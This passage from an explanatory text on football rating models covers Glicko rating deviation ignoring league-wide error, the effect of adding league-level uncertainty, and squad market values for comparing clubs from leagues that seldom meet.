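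Glicko's rating deviation has a similar flaw, because it treats each team's error as separate. Domestic matches therefore shrink it even if the whole league is rated too high or too low. Shelopugin and Sirotkin give Arsenal a rating deviation of 51 and the Japanese club Kashima Antlers one of 59. By this measure the two ratings are almost equally precise, but the model's forecasts were much closer to the results for English clubs abroad than for Japanese ones.

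A forecaster could add a separate uncertainty for each league's level. Suppose a club leads a foreign opponent by 200 points, both clubs have a rating deviation of 55, and each league's level is uncertain by 80 points. Glicko's formula gives the favourite an expected score of 0.75 without the league uncertainty and 0.74 with it. If the true gap is zero, both forecasts are badly wrong. The added uncertainty is therefore less useful for correcting the forecast than as a warning to readers, or as a reason to let the next international results move the whole league's ratings.

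Player market values can help compare clubs that never meet, because players move between leagues, which puts their values on a common scale. Peeters found that squad values forecast national-team matches better than Elo. Csurilla and Csató found the two about equally accurate in UEFA club competitions, and concluded that seeding by Elo alone would remain close to the best available. But clubs from different European leagues play each other often, so that result is little evidence of how much squad values would help in comparing teams from, say, Asia and South America.

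Squad values also have regional errors, so a forecaster should use them mainly to set or adjust the overall level of a league whose clubs rarely play clubs from other leagues, and should rank the clubs within that league by domestic results.
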